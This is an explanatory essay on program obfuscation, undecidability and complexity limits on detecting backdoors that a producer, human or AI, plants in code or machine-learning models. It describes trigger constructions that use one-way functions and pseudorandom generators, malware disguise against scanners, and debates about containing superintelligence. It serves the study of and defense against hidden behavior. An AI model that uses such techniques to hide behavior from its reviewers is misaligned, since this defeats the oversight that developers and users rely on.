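# Program obfuscation theory and the limits of inspecting code for hidden behavior

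## What a code reviewer is asked to decide

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program before anyone relies on it. Most reviewers look for honest mistakes. It is harder to find something the author hid on purpose, and three branches of theory bear on how well anyone can do it. Computability theory studies which questions about programs an algorithm can answer at all. Complexity theory studies how much time the answers take. The theory of program obfuscation, a part of cryptography, studies how far an author can scramble a program's text without changing its behavior.

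A producer writes a program or trains a model and gives it to a reviewer, who has the complete source and a limited amount of computing time. Either party may be a human or an AI. The producer may have included planted behavior, which is behavior added deliberately that the program's stated purpose does not call for. Ordinary use would soon reveal planted behavior that appeared all the time, so a careful producer ties it to a trigger, which is an input or set of inputs on which the behavior appears.

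Suppose a producer has added one line to a routine that controls access to a computer system. The routine receives a 128-bit string, about the length of a common cryptographic key, and should accept the string only if it is on the list of staff credentials.

```
admit(x):
    if x is on the staff list:                    return YES
    if x = 5be1c09a47f2d83e6601b7c4fa92d35e:      return YES
    return NO
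```

In this form a reader will spot the extra line and ask what the constant is for. A better option for the producer is to pick a one-way function f, which anyone can compute quickly and nobody can feasibly reverse, and to write "if f(x) = h", where h is the value of f on the secret string. The string then appears nowhere in the source. Real login systems store passwords in a similar form, so the line might pass for a normal one. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) based their proof that perfect obfuscation is impossible on a program of this shape, which returns a fixed value on one secret string and zeros on every other.

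AI raises the stakes because it produces so much code and is so skilled at producing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51 percent in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Using AI to review code has not obviously fixed this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Anthropic also estimates that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the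 bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. A system that sees what expert engineers overlook could presumably also hide something where they would overlook it. A more capable reviewer would narrow that gap, but the cryptographic limits apply to any reviewer with limited computing time, human or AI.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Does this program have a backdoor?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it may want any of four things.

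Finding a trigger means producing the secret string, while deciding whether one exists requires only a yes or no. The line with the one-way function shows how much these tasks can differ in difficulty. A reviewer who reads it has good reason to suspect that a trigger exists but no way to compute it. Even then, the reviewer cannot be sure there is one. If f behaves like a random function from 128-bit strings to 128-bit strings, about 37 percent of the possible values of h are never outputs of f, and the line does nothing if h is one of them.

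*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines these two tasks separately. The weaker guarantee for the attacker is that, without the secret key, no efficient algorithm that only runs the models can find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The much stronger guarantee is that no efficient algorithm can tell a tampered model from a clean one, even when given all the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

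A defender can make the trigger harmless without doing either of these. Suppose that a second routine, written by someone with no connection to the producer, must also approve every login. The secret string stops working, and nobody has to learn what it was or whether there was one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop methods of this kind for machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare them to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no damage if there were none. A related task is to judge a single input as it arrives, which doesn't require finding the secret string beforehand. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a model and one input and ask only whether that input sets off the trigger.

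A reviewer may also be asked to decide whether a flaw was deliberate. Theorems about finding, detecting and disarming triggers do not address intent, because intent is not a property of code. A developer who forgets to delete a test credential can leave exactly the same text behind as one who plants it.

Christiano and colleagues give a stronger example, using functions that return 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. If an attacker can choose both the original and the altered version after learning which string is the trigger, they can make adding a backdoor look identical to removing one, and no detection method beats a coin flip. Suppose one version of the access routine admits Alice and another does not. Somebody may have planted either a way in for Alice or a lockout. A reviewer can check the staff list to see which version is wrong, but determining whether anyone meant it requires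 other evidence, such as who made the change and what they told their colleagues.

### What testing can and cannot reach

Trying inputs, the obvious way to look for a trigger, is very unlikely to find one that is 128 bits long. There are 2¹²⁸ strings of that length, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that runs a billion tests a second gets through about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ of them in a year, so its chance of hitting a given trigger in that time is roughly 10⁻²². A million such machines would raise the chance to 10⁻¹⁶. The single machine would have to run for about 5 × 10²¹ years to have even odds, some 400 billion times the age of the universe.

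Choosing tests cleverly does not help if the producer drew the secret string at random. Until a test hits the trigger, the tampered routine gives the same answers as a clean one, so each test that misses rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings.

Random testing works well against behavior that is merely uncommon, but it is close to useless against behavior that someone made rare on purpose, because each further bit in the trigger doubles the tester's work and adds almost none for the producer. At a billion random tests a second, a trigger that depends on 32 bits of the input turns up after about four seconds on average. With 64 bits, the average wait is about 585 years. If the planted behavior appears on a fraction p of all inputs, a tester needs about 3/p random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

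Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan-approval model from an outside firm. The bank can reliably measure the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but this check will miss wrong decisions on particular applications that almost never occur in the data. A dishonest supplier would use those applications.

Reading the code is therefore the only hope of finding the hidden behavior. No feasible amount of testing would reveal it in the plain version of the access routine, but a reader would spot it in ten seconds. Barak and colleagues center their argument on this difference between running a program and having its code. They describe a program as "a succinct description of the function", and whoever holds it can analyze it, take it apart or feed it to other programs, none of which is possible with a list of answers. Theorists call it black-box access when one can run the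 program on chosen inputs without seeing inside, and white-box access when one has the complete code or weights. It is hard to determine how much white-box access helps against a producer who has prepared for it.

### The terms of the problem

Calling the extra line a fault requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. The access routine's specification fits in one sentence: for every 128-bit string x, admit(x) is YES exactly when x is on the staff list. Few real programs have a specification this complete. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* mentions a typical partial one, "user A can never read user B's data". A reviewer who established that this property holds would have ruled out one kind of harm but not the others.

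The specification describes what the routine computes, so it concerns semantic properties. If two programs compute the same function, they either both have a given semantic property or both lack it. "Admits some string that is not on the list" is one such property. "Contains a 32-digit constant" is a textual property, and a producer can remove it by rewriting the line. Textual properties are often trivial to check, but a reviewer nearly always wants to know about a semantic one, and most practical methods use the text as a clue to it.

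Theorists model a program as either a Turing machine or a circuit. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that accepts inputs of any length and may run forever. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, takes inputs of a fixed length, and always halts. The access routine can be written as a circuit. With two-input AND and OR gates, the planted line takes 127 AND gates, one OR gate to join it to the rest, and a NOT gate for every zero in the secret string. This adds at most 256 gates to a design that may have millions.

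The kind of limit a reviewer faces depends on the model of computation. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can answer some questions about Turing machines. A reviewer can always answer such questions about a circuit by trying every input, but this can take too long.

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 128, n³ is about two million, while 2ⁿ is about 3 × 10³⁸, the infeasible number from the testing calculation. The definition also admits running times such as n¹⁰⁰, which are too slow to use in practice. A probability is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the total chance is still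 negligible. Both definitions describe what happens as n grows. Whether 128 bits is enough against a real attacker has to be estimated separately, from the best known attacks.

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how hard they are to answer and how hard the answers are to check. P contains the questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an efficient algorithm can check, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. "Does this circuit admit a string that is not on the list?" is in NP, because the string itself is the evidence. "Is this circuit clean?" is the opposite question, so it is in coNP. A reviewer who finds a trigger can quickly prove that the circuit is not clean by typing it in, but one who searches for a month and finds nothing has no comparable evidence to show. Unless NP and coNP are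 equal, some clean circuits have no short, easily checked proof that they are clean.

None of this would hold if P equaled NP, since an efficient algorithm could then find triggers in circuits as easily as check them. Most researchers believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a version of the question about circuits that add and multiply, which theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P≠NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

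Cryptography needs more than P≠NP, which would guarantee only that some instances of a problem are hard. A producer who wants to hide a string needs typical instances to be hard, and a one-way function provides this. A function f is one-way if it is efficient to compute and, when someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. If one-way functions exist, then P≠NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. Cryptographers have candidates that have resisted attack for decades, and results that depend on these candidates are conditional on their being one-way.

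Computational indistinguishability makes precise the idea that a reviewer "can't tell the difference". It compares two distributions, X and Y, for instance the clean routines an honest producer might deliver and the tampered ones a dishonest producer might deliver. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

is negligible. Suppose a reviewer receives one routine, drawn with equal odds from one distribution or the other. Then no efficient method of inspection identifies its origin with probability more than negligibly above one half. The definition has to speak of distributions, because for any two fixed programs with different texts there is a trivial test that tells them apart, namely one with a copy of the first program written into it. A reviewer in practice has no such copy to compare against.

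## Rice's theorem: no procedure decides behavior for all programs

If programs may run for any length of time on inputs of any length, no method can reach a correct verdict on every program, even if the reviewer can take any finite amount of time. Henry Gordon Rice showed this in his 1951 dissertation and published the result in 1953.

Rice's theorem covers any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always stop with a correct answer about whether the program has the property. A program may run forever on some inputs, and this counts as part of what the program computes.

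### From the halting problem to planted behavior

The proof starts from the halting problem: given a program M and an input w, does M ever stop when run on w? Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this for every M and w. Suppose that one did, and call it halts. Then anyone could write this program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):   loop forever
    otherwise:        stop
```

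When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist.

Next, suppose someone offers a checker that always stops and correctly says whether a program never performs the planted action. Pick any M and w, and write:

```
P(x):
    simulate M on w and discard the output
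    perform the planted action
```

Writing P is mechanical, and nobody needs to run it. P only simulates M, so nothing M does counts as an action of P. P reaches its second line and misbehaves on every input if M halts on w, and is harmless otherwise. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on P to determine whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker cannot exist.

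The same construction works for any other semantic property. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E has the property. Let Q be a program that lacks it, and let P be a program that simulates M on w and then behaves like Q. P computes the same function as Q if M halts and as E if M does not, so P has the property exactly when M runs forever. (If E lacks the property, let Q be a program that has it. P then has the property exactly when M halts.) The argument fails for textual properties because P computes the same function as E or Q but has different text.

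The proof already assumes that the reviewer has the full source code and unlimited time, so more access or time would not help. A more capable AI reviewer would still be an algorithm, so the proof applies to it too.

As with circuits, misbehavior is easier to confirm than its absence. Running a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps eventually reveals any planted action, but it never confirms that a program is harmless. Nor can every harmless program come with finite evidence of its harmlessness that an algorithm could check. If it did, a reviewer could search for that evidence and for misbehavior at the same time, and one search would have to succeed. This would decide whether any given program is harmless, which Rice's theorem rules out.

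In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who must approve programs written by an AI assistant. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short, and nothing in it is hidden. It is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. The conjecture holds for every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so testing will not show any time soon whether the program is harmless.

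### Viruses written against their detectors

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal treatment of computer viruses, reached a similar result by a more direct route. A virus in Cohen's sense is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a perfect detector D existed and described a program that calls it:

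```
CV:
    if D(CV) = "not a virus":   infect another program
    otherwise:                  do nothing
```

If the detector D flags the program CV, then CV infects nothing and is not a virus. If D clears CV, then CV infects other programs and is a virus, so D is wrong in both cases. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text, so CV can pass itself to D. The 1987 journal paper *Computer Viruses* presents this argument.

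Cohen used the same device to show that no algorithm can decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Each version calls the supposed equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. Otherwise they behave identically. So a reviewer who wants to clear a rewritten program by comparing it with a trusted original has no algorithm that works on every pair.

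So for every detector, there is a virus that defeats it. Each virus might still have some detector that catches it, as Cohen thought. He gave the example of a virus that puts the line 1234567 at the start of every program it infects. A scanner can look for that line, but an attacker can then change it to 123456.

Chess and White (2000) showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that a single virus can change as it spreads so that no detector can catch every copy without also flagging something harmless. Each copy contains a subroutine, which it runs on its own text. If the subroutine returns "infected", the copy exits. Otherwise it spreads, putting a randomly generated subroutine into the new copy. Random generation can produce any program, so for any detector, one possible copy has that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags that copy, the copy does nothing, and the detector has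 raised a false alarm. If the detector clears it, the copy spreads, and the detector has missed a virus.

In practice that false alarm would do very little harm. A scanner could flag every program that contains the fixed part of the virus's text. It would catch every copy, and the only harmless programs it flagged would be ones nobody needs, built from the virus's own code around a subroutine that happens to disable the virus.

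### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not rule out a procedure that only has to handle some programs, may decline to answer, or may make mistakes in one direction.

A particular program may be easy to judge. A reader can prove in a few lines that the access routine admits only staff once the planted line is removed. Nobody can currently judge the Goldbach program, but the theorem doesn't rule out that someone eventually will.

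A checker can also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" and always be correct when it gives one of the first two answers. One crude method is to call a program safe if its text contains no instruction for the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle applied simple methods of this kind to all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. The methods certified 98.2 percent of the programs as safe and were never wrong.

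A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove harmless is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never admits a harmful program but rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound checker fails to certify some harmless program only slightly longer than the checker itself. This program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and misbehaves if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept such evidence, because the program would then misbehave. The search therefore never ends, so the program is harmless even though the checker cannot certify it.

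Pérez-Acle also drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe, and among the programs whose status was known, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Programs that defeat a checker therefore rarely arise by chance, which is reassuring when reviewing honest code. This offers little reassurance to a reviewer who suspects deliberately hidden behavior, because the producer can choose one of those rare programs.

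Rice's theorem does not apply to programs with bounded time or memory. If a program must stop within T steps, a reviewer can find out what it does on a given input by running it for T steps. With m bits of memory, a program has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. Checking behavior can still take a lot of computation under either bound. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that finishes well within the limit is wrong about this program, so one that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program in a sandbox.

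### Guarantees by refusal

A programming language can make a property easy to check by giving the programmer fewer ways to write things. Type systems do this. They assign a kind of value to each expression and refuse any program in which the kinds do not match. Suppose the access routine has to be written in a language with these two rules:

```
lookup(s)   returns a "pass for s" if s is on the staff list, otherwise NO
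admit(x)    must return a "pass for x" or NO
```

The language offers no other way to create a pass, and the login system grants access only for a pass. The type checker accepts each return statement in admit only if the value is NO or the result of lookup(x). The planted line returns YES, which is not a pass, so the checker rejects the program. A craftier producer might write a program that waits for the secret string and then returns lookup(s), where s is Alice's credential. The checker rejects that too, because the pass is for s rather than for x.

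The checker does not examine the conditions under which a line runs, so the producer gains nothing by hiding the secret string behind a one-way function. The reviewer can rule out unauthorized entry without knowing whether a trigger exists. The check takes a single pass through the text.

The checker also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a routine saves a lookup by returning YES as soon as it recognizes the first string on the staff list. It admits nobody it shouldn't, but it fails the check, so its author has to rewrite it. The guarantee covers only what the types express, so a routine that passes could still lock Alice out or run forever. It also depends on lookup and the type checker being correct.

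Crude rules can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule on very small finite machines that rejected any machine containing the forbidden action. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Engineers accept such losses where the stakes justify them. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe. Alternatively, the producer can supply the proof with the program so that the checker doesn't have to find one.

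### Is AI alignment undecidable?

Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running a program R on data D will harm humans. It then builds a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if that computation finishes. This is the same construction as the program P, and it shows that Harm is not computable.

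To extend the argument to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such machines in general. They consider restricting the class of programs, as engineers do for train scheduling, but reject this because problems such as epidemics and climate change require more general systems. They think a method for judging whether a machine is harmful would, at best, have a small but positive error rate.

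The conclusion depends heavily on their definition of containment, which requires a control that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A control that blocks anything doubtful doesn't meet this definition, even if it lets no harm through. The theorem rules out separating harmful cases from harmless ones exactly, but most people who worry about superintelligence would accept a somewhat less useful machine if it were safe.

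The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge raised a different objection a few weeks after publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This second argument is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code, but they usually do so under time limits, and the theorem does not apply to time-limited runs.

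Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI. They argue that developers should instead start from components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties, which yields unlimited systems that are safe by construction. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A neural network that reads L bits and performs a fixed amount of computation always halts, so in principle a reviewer could check all 2ᴸ inputs. It takes less computation to run a "judge" program on each output and substitute a harmless default for any output it rejects.

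Their title claims too much for halting, however. Consider this program, which accepts numbers of any size:

```
S(n):
    simulate M on w for n steps
    if M halted within those steps:   perform the planted action
    otherwise:                        stop
```

S stops on every input, whatever M is. But it misbehaves on some input exactly when M halts on w, so no algorithm can decide whether programs of this kind are harmless. Even if the reviewer knows that a program always stops, they also need a fixed input length, as in the neural network example, or a single cap on the number of steps for all inputs. A program that stops within T steps can read at most T symbols of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

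Melo and colleagues propose such a cap for AI agents, which run a model repeatedly in a loop and may otherwise never stop. They suggest limiting the number of states to about 2⁸⁰, which they call tractable, but checking that many states at a billion per second would take about 38 million years. They also concede that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned, and that the hard part of their filter is writing a judge that recognizes harm. Despite these problems, they are right that developers can choose to build systems whose properties can be proved.

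The most direct reply is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite system, but uses a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems. A company that deploys one known system doesn't need such a certificate, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to modify itself might become any finite system, and that no algorithm can tell in general whether the next modification will preserve safety. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

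That last step does not follow. A system that alternates forever between two versions, both proved safe, never stops changing, yet anyone can certify it. The undecidability result applies when a method must handle every program and the modification rule can turn safe programs into unsafe ones. A developer can choose a better rule, such as installing a new version only after a sound checker has approved it. The checker would reject some harmless improvements, and how much that would hold back a very capable AI is an open question.

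Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and claim to prove that misalignment is inevitable. But undecidability means only that no algorithm can correctly classify every system as aligned or misaligned. It does not make any given system misaligned. They recommend running diverse AI agents that keep one another in check. Their experiment, which has no bearing on the proof, had language models debate ten ethical topics and found that open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones when contrarian agents pushed them.

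*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives stronger grounds for its pessimism about verification. It cites results that some checks on neural networks and AI policies are NP-complete or coNP-complete, so an algorithm can perform them, but probably not efficiently. Barak and colleagues also discuss scaled-down versions of Rice's theorem in which the reviewer has limited time. Limits of this kind still apply to programs that have a fixed input length and always stop, such as a single pass through a neural network.

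## Programs with finite inputs: from undecidable to intractable

Once a program's inputs and running time are bounded, the obstacle to judging it is the amount of computation required. Nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ inputs of the access routine, so the reviewer needs to know whether another method always finds the answer faster. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

In 2013, Bueno, Compton and colleagues showed how this shift from undecidable to intractable applies to one kind of malware in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*. A packed program carries its harmful part in compressed or encrypted form, then unpacks and runs it. Security researchers had often cited a proof that no algorithm can detect unpacking in every program. Bueno and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable for programs with limited memory, though the algorithm in their proof would run for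 much longer than the lifetime of the universe. When they limited the programs' running time instead, the problem was NP-complete.

### Detection as circuit satisfiability

Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. It is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Trevisan (2019) proves this in *Notes for Lecture 19*. Every problem in NP has an efficient checker for proposed solutions, and for solutions of a fixed length one can write that checker as a circuit. A solution then exists exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1.

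Deciding whether a trigger exists is the same problem. Suppose the staff list is empty, so that the access routine should admit nobody, and take any circuit C:

```
admit(x):
    if C(x) = 1:   return YES
    return NO
```

This routine has a trigger exactly when C is satisfiable. C might check whether x encodes a school timetable without clashes. A reviewer who could efficiently judge every routine of this form could also efficiently determine whether any given school's timetabling problem has a solution. Bueno and colleagues use a similar program in their proof: it contains a logical formula, reads a proposed solution, and unpacks its payload if the solution satisfies the formula.

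Sometimes the reviewer has a clean reference program and needs only to check whether the delivered one matches it. The reviewer can build a circuit that runs both programs on the same input and outputs 1 if they disagree. The programs match if and only if no input makes this circuit output 1, and deciding whether that is true is coNP-complete. Having a reference does not help in the worst case, because the reference may be a circuit that always outputs 0, and checking whether the delivered circuit C matches it means deciding whether C is satisfiable.

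Recognizing a virus that experts have already studied can be just as hard. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) shows this with a virus that changes as it spreads. Each new copy tests the next candidate solution to a logical formula and records whether any candidate has worked so far. A file that records a success can descend from the original virus only if the formula has a solution, so a detector must determine whether one exists. As with Chess and White's virus, allowing a few harmless false alarms avoids the problem, and Spinellis notes that such a scanner can run in linear time.

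### Why a planter needs more than NP-completeness

NP-completeness does not guarantee that a particular backdoor is hard to find, because the circuit its producer writes may be an easy instance. For example, the original planted line compares x with a constant, so anyone can solve that instance of circuit satisfiability by reading the constant.

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda made an early attempt to use an NP-complete problem to hide malware from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They replaced constants in the program, such as the address of the next instruction, with calculations. One kind of calculation contains a 3SAT formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of three conditions to hold. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete. The program assigns random values to the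 variables and sets a bit to 0 if any clause fails. The formula has no solution, so the bit is always 0, but a static analyzer can be certain of this only by showing that the formula is unsolvable. Moser and colleagues called their scheme provably hard for any static analyzer.

That proof covers only the worst case. The paper describes formulas of more than 200 clauses as large, and these sometimes made the program 30 times longer. A random 3SAT formula usually has no solution only if it has more than about 4.3 clauses per variable, so a formula with 200 clauses would need to have at most about 47 variables. Modern solvers can solve a formula of that size in a fraction of a second.

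The scheme still beat the detectors of its day. Moser and colleagues disguised three worms and tested them on four commercial virus scanners and a research tool that looked for a worm's behavior rather than particular bytes. The research tool had recognized all three worms before they were disguised, but missed them all afterward. Two of the scanners also missed all three, and the other two missed one each. The result is only weak evidence about NP-hardness, because they found that a simpler way of disguising constants, which didn't rely on a hard problem, was enough.

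One recommended way to check a suspicious program is to run it and watch what happens. This works well against worms, which spread by definition, but badly against planted behavior with a 128-bit trigger, which the reviewer's test runs will almost certainly never set off.

To hide a backdoor's trigger from a reviewer who has the code, the producer needs a problem that is hard on average, such as inverting a one-way function. The producer must also know the solution in order to use the backdoor. With a one-way function, the producer can pick the trigger x first and then compute f(x). A producer who picked a hard formula at random wouldn't know the trigger any more than the reviewer would.

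### A branch that may be live or dead

When the planted line uses a one-way function, the reviewer cannot find the trigger but has good reason to think that there is one. With a pseudorandom generator, the producer can conceal even that. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random string of the same length. Cryptographers know how to build one from any one-way function. Suppose that G doubles the length of its seed, from 128 bits to 256:

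```
admit(x):
    if x is on the staff list:   return YES
    if G(x) = h:                 return YES
    return NO
```

Here h is a 256-bit constant written out in the source. A dishonest producer picks a secret seed s at random and sets h = G(s). The branch is then live, and s opens it. Another producer draws all 256 bits of h at random, perhaps as a placeholder. G has at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, one for each seed, while there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of h. The probability that a random h has a preimage, meaning a seed that G maps to it, is therefore at most

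2¹²⁸ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

So the second producer's branch is almost surely dead, and no input will ever open it.

University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) has a toy generator that turns 3-bit seeds into 4-bit outputs. The seeds from 000 to 111 give, in order, 1011, 0001, 1100, 1100, 0100, 1001, 0000 and 0101. If a branch runs only when the generator's output equals h, it is live when h is 0100, because the seed 100 produces that output. The branch is dead when h is 1111, which no seed produces. A reviewer can check eight seeds by hand, but each additional seed bit doubles the work, while a longer output adds almost none.

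With 128-bit seeds, no efficient reviewer can tell the live routine from the dead one. If a reviewer could, with 90 percent accuracy in both cases, anyone could use it to break G. Given a string y that is either an output of G or random, they would put y in place of h, give the routine to the reviewer, and take a verdict of "live" to mean that y is an output of G and "dead" to mean that it is random. They would be right 90 percent of the time, but no efficient test of a pseudorandom generator does noticeably better than a coin flip. The same argument rules out any advantage that is more than negligible.

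Outputs of G can pass for random even though almost no 256-bit string is an output. Oregon State University's *Pseudorandom Generators* explains that it is unclear how a tester could exploit the rarity of outputs. A reviewer could look h up in a list of known outputs, but each entry would catch only about one live routine in 2¹²⁸. To do better, the reviewer would need to recognize a huge number of outputs at once, and they need not follow any easily described pattern.

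The source is four lines long, not counting G, which may be a published standard, and the reviewer can understand all of it. But the reviewer doesn't know how h was chosen and can't learn anything useful about that from its value. A reviewer who believes that one in a hundred branches like this is live has no reason to revise that estimate after studying h. A producer can prove that the branch is live by revealing s, but a producer who drew h at random has no known quick way to prove that the branch is dead.

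The reviewer can still see the branch, notice that the specification doesn't call for it, and delete it, which is safe in either case. A producer who wants to prevent this has to hide the branch itself, which requires obfuscation.

### How far automated tools get

Engineers have solved very large satisfiability problems even though satisfiability is NP-complete. A modern solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction. It then identifies the guesses responsible and adds a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. On highly structured problems, a few such rules can eliminate most of the possibilities.

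Such problems are common in chip design. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2023) describe how engineers use solvers to check that a circuit still computes the same function after software optimizes it. A small example in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology (2022) compares "a or b, but not both" with "a without b, or b without a". The solver receives a formula that is true whenever the two expressions give different results. If it finds the formula unsatisfiable, the expressions are equivalent. Checking this equivalence is the coNP-complete matching problem, but the optimizer was not designed to make the two versions hard to compare.

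Model checkers go further and examine how a system behaves over many steps. Bueno and colleagues measure the tools' progress in flip-flops, or one-bit memory cells. A design with n flip-flops has 2ⁿ possible states. The first model checkers, in the early 1980s, could handle about 16 flip-flops, and by 2013 the best could handle around 5,000. Bounded model checking, one of the advances in between, writes out the first k steps of a system as a single formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver. It worked for designs with several hundred flip-flops, but could only find errors that appeared within about ten steps.

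Symbolic execution applies solvers to ordinary software. It runs the program with an unknown x in place of a concrete input. At each branch, it records the condition for going each way, then uses a solver to find an input that meets all the conditions along a path. For the original planted line, the condition is that x equals 5be1c09a47f2d83e6601b7c4fa92d35e, so the solver returns the secret string immediately.

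These tools also overcame much of what had defeated static analysis in 2007. *LOOP*, a detection method from 2015, collects the branch conditions in a program as it runs and uses a solver to find those that always have the same outcome. Obfuscators insert such conditions to confuse a reader. The method also works against the disguised constants that Moser and colleagues had introduced. Bardin (2017) lists the strengths of dynamic symbolic execution, which combines real runs with symbolic ones, as correctness, robustness and no false alarms, but also calls it incomplete. Any path it reports is real, but it may not find them all. Forty independent branches in a row give about a trillion paths, and a loop can add more each time it repeats.

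The live-or-dead branch defeats symbolic execution with just one extra path. The tool finds the branch and passes the solver the constraint G(x) = h. The solver must find a seed x that satisfies it or show that none exists. Cryptographic functions are designed to mix their input so thoroughly that guessing some of its bits reveals almost nothing about the others, which leaves the solver few useful rules to learn. Its search is not much better than trying seeds one by one. If it runs out of time, the reviewer has learned nothing about whether the branch is live.

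This protection depends on the producer's choice of function. A CRC, a checksum that many file formats use to catch accidental errors, doesn't provide it, though its output may look just as scrambled to a reader. Each output bit of a CRC is a sum of input bits, possibly flipped, so a reviewer can find a matching input by solving linear equations. Running a solver on an unexplained condition is therefore worthwhile, even though failing to find an input proves little.

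Solvers will keep improving, and AI is starting to help, as in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025). But if a solver can only try seeds one by one, a thousandfold speedup lets it handle about ten more bits of seed, and the producer can add ten bits with almost no extra work. If a solver could handle G efficiently at every seed length, G would not be pseudorandom.

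### If P equaled NP

An efficient algorithm for circuit satisfiability would let a reviewer find triggers as well as detect them. The reviewer would first ask whether any string activates the branch. If so, they would ask whether one of those strings starts with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and repeat for each remaining bit. After 129 questions they would know the whole 128-bit trigger. They could also check any circuit against a clean reference.

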